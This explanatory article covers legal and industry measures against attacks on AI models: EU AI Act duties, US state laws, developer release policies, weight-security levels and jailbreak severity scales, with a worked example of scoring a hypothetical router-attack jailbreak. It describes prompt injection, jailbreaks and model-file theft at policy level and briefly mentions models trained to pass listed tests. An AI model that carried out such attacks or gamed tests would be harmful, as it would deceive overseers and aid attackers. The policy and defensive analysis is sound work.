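Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some protection against attack for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An email assistant would not normally count as high-risk, but it could if an employer used it to rank job applications.

A high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, its developer must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack:

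- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained parts that the developer builds on
- adversarial examples
- attacks on confidentiality, such as extracting private training data from a model

The developer must also deal with flaws in the model. Prompt injection is not on the list, but it fits the general duty well when a stranger's email redirects an assistant. A jailbreak fits less well, because the person typing it is often an authorised user.

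Article 15 does not set a maximum attack success rate or a number of attempts that a system must withstand. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, and for most high-risk uses the developer assesses its own compliance. The standards were late, which was a main reason the duties were postponed. Under the amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, the duties apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 December 2027. They apply to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, from 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

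Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties under Article 55 of the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test each model by attacking it, document the results, reduce any serious risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

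A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based a sample framework mainly on that code. In the framework, a developer identifies risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. Developers make that last decision themselves, although the Commission can challenge it.

### American measures

Congress has passed no specific safety requirements for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, according to WIRED. Several states have.

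| Measure | What developers must do or promise | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| California law | Publish safety reports | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York law | Publish safety reports | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois law | Have outside auditors evaluate their safety practices | Binding once it takes effect |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |

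Disclosure lets outsiders compare a developer's promises with its results, but a developer could largely satisfy a disclosure rule by accurately describing weak safeguards. The audits in Illinois could reveal more, especially if auditors attack the models themselves instead of only checking that staff followed the company's procedures.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord, but nobody can enforce it in court. The licence requirement that the federal government imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 was binding, but the government had published no standard that the company's repairs had to meet.

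### Tying release to safeguards

Some developers had already set conditions for releasing their own models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first such policy to September 2023 and lists twelve developers that have one. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body, are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all have published policies that cover advanced cyber threats.

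The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how developers determine when a model needs more safeguards. A developer identifies the most severe risks and sets a capability threshold for each, such as the ability to give a novice serious help with a weapon. It then tests whether a model has reached the threshold. If the model has, and could enable serious harm without further protection, the developer must add safeguards.

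In May 2025 Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could do this, but its policy treated the uncertainty as reason enough for the protections. Anthropic added classifiers that screened for content about such weapons. It also tightened the protection of the model's parameters, for example by requiring two people to authorise access to them and limiting how fast data could leave its systems. At a limit of 10 megabits a second, stealing a one-terabyte model file would take more than nine days, which would give security staff time to notice.

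OpenAI's policy has two levels, High and Critical, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as at release. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers got access to the model's full cyber abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI plans to widen that group gradually.

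Restricting access in this way lets the developer consider who is asking, which a classifier cannot judge from the request alone. Anthropic gives this reason for blocking penetration testing and exploit writing in Claude Fable 5 until the company can better identify legitimate users. The restriction works only as well as the identity checks behind it, and honest testers outside the approved group lose a useful tool.

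Developers can also change their own rules. Anthropic's policy once required it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since February 2026, dropped that commitment, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor. Since 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

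The argument for such exceptions is that if a careful company stops alone, it may only lose the market to a careless one. But companies are most tempted to skip safeguards when they face competition, so these exceptions lift the condition when it is most needed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, calls on Anthropic to reverse the change.

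### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A condition such as "fix serious jailbreaks before release" requires the parties to agree on which jailbreaks are serious. The dispute over Fable 5 arose partly because Anthropic and the government had no shared way to describe a serious jailbreak. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level represents a danger several times greater than the one below.

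The scale adds four scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, and breadth is how many different offensive tasks it works on. The other two scores are how easily someone can find the technique and how easily they can turn it into an attack. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Reviewers may raise that level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

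*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Anthropic's examples of how it rates jailbreaks. A public prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a simple SQL injection of the kind found in tutorials rates CJS-0. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, would have been severe when the flaw became public in December 2021, but would rate zero today because every scanner can find it.

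The Frontier Model Forum released a similar scheme for the whole industry, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, in November 2026. Version 1.0 is a draft open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The framework scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on capability gain and capability scope, which measure severity, and on ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which measure likelihood. The four scores together produce a rating from low to critical.

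Suppose a tester with a privileged account spends weeks and a lot of computing power finding a prompt that makes a model write attacks on one make of office router. The attacks are as good as the model could produce with no safeguards. The prompt works for nothing else, but a novice who has it can get a finished attack just by pasting it in.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | The router jailbreak |
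|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards | 3 |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign | 0 |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up | 0 |

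If someone posts the jailbreak's wording online, its score for ease of discovery rises from 0 to 3, although the jailbreak itself has not changed. If a freely available model can later attack the same router equally well, the score for capability gain falls to 0. High scores elsewhere can't make up for that, because capability gain sets a minimum and a maximum for the rest. The developer should still deal with a jailbreak that scores 0 for capability gain, but through ordinary policies and security ratings.

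Giving capability gain this role makes sense for deciding what to fix first. But a rating can understate how serious a jailbreak is if the testers tried only easy tasks, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Based on Anthropic's account of those tests, the jailbreak that led to the suspension would rate CJS-0 or close to it.

The moving baseline also means that when one company releases a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models are rated less serious on both scales, even though attackers are better off than before. The ratings are therefore useful for comparing jailbreaks at a given time, but misleading as a measure of how much danger AI poses to the public.

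Both scales also leave out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) points out that the same jailbreak does far more damage in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Its writer, who helped found a competing scoring project, also objects to letting developers own the scale used to rate their products. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft also considers context and judges an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data.

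### Whether written duties produce protection

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. In tests published the same month, FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and none for the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All three companies had frameworks, so having one is little indication of how strong a company's safeguards are.

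Even the leading developers do not protect their model files well enough. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That may be enough against criminals but not against the best state-backed hackers. Anthropic acknowledged this in its August risk report and said that no leading developer had reached the required level. Isolating systems and restricting staff access would help, but both would slow research, so each company has a reason to wait for the others.

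Binding rules would remove much of that reason by applying to every competitor at once. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards for each, as they do for nuclear sites and dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do in banks, and would see decisions while staff were still making them. They could check whether a promised classifier is running, which no one can confirm by reading a published framework.

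The argument against detailed rules is that they become outdated quickly and can reward paperwork. This happened in conventional security with CVSS, a score from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws. For years American agencies set repair deadlines by the score, although it doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that fixing flaws by CVSS severity alone reduced risk no better than picking them at random. CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a method that takes account of real attacks. A law that named today's jailbreaks would have the same problem, since developers could train their models to pass the listed tests.

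Vague rules stay relevant longer than specific ones, but an auditor can't easily fail anyone for lacking an "appropriate" level of robustness. A rule could address both problems by requiring outside experts to attack each major model for a set number of hours before release, using methods they choose, and to publish the results. This would cost more than checking documents and require more skilled testers than governments now employ. The testers would also need legal protection because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note, researchers who find jailbreaks still have no safe and reliable way to report them.
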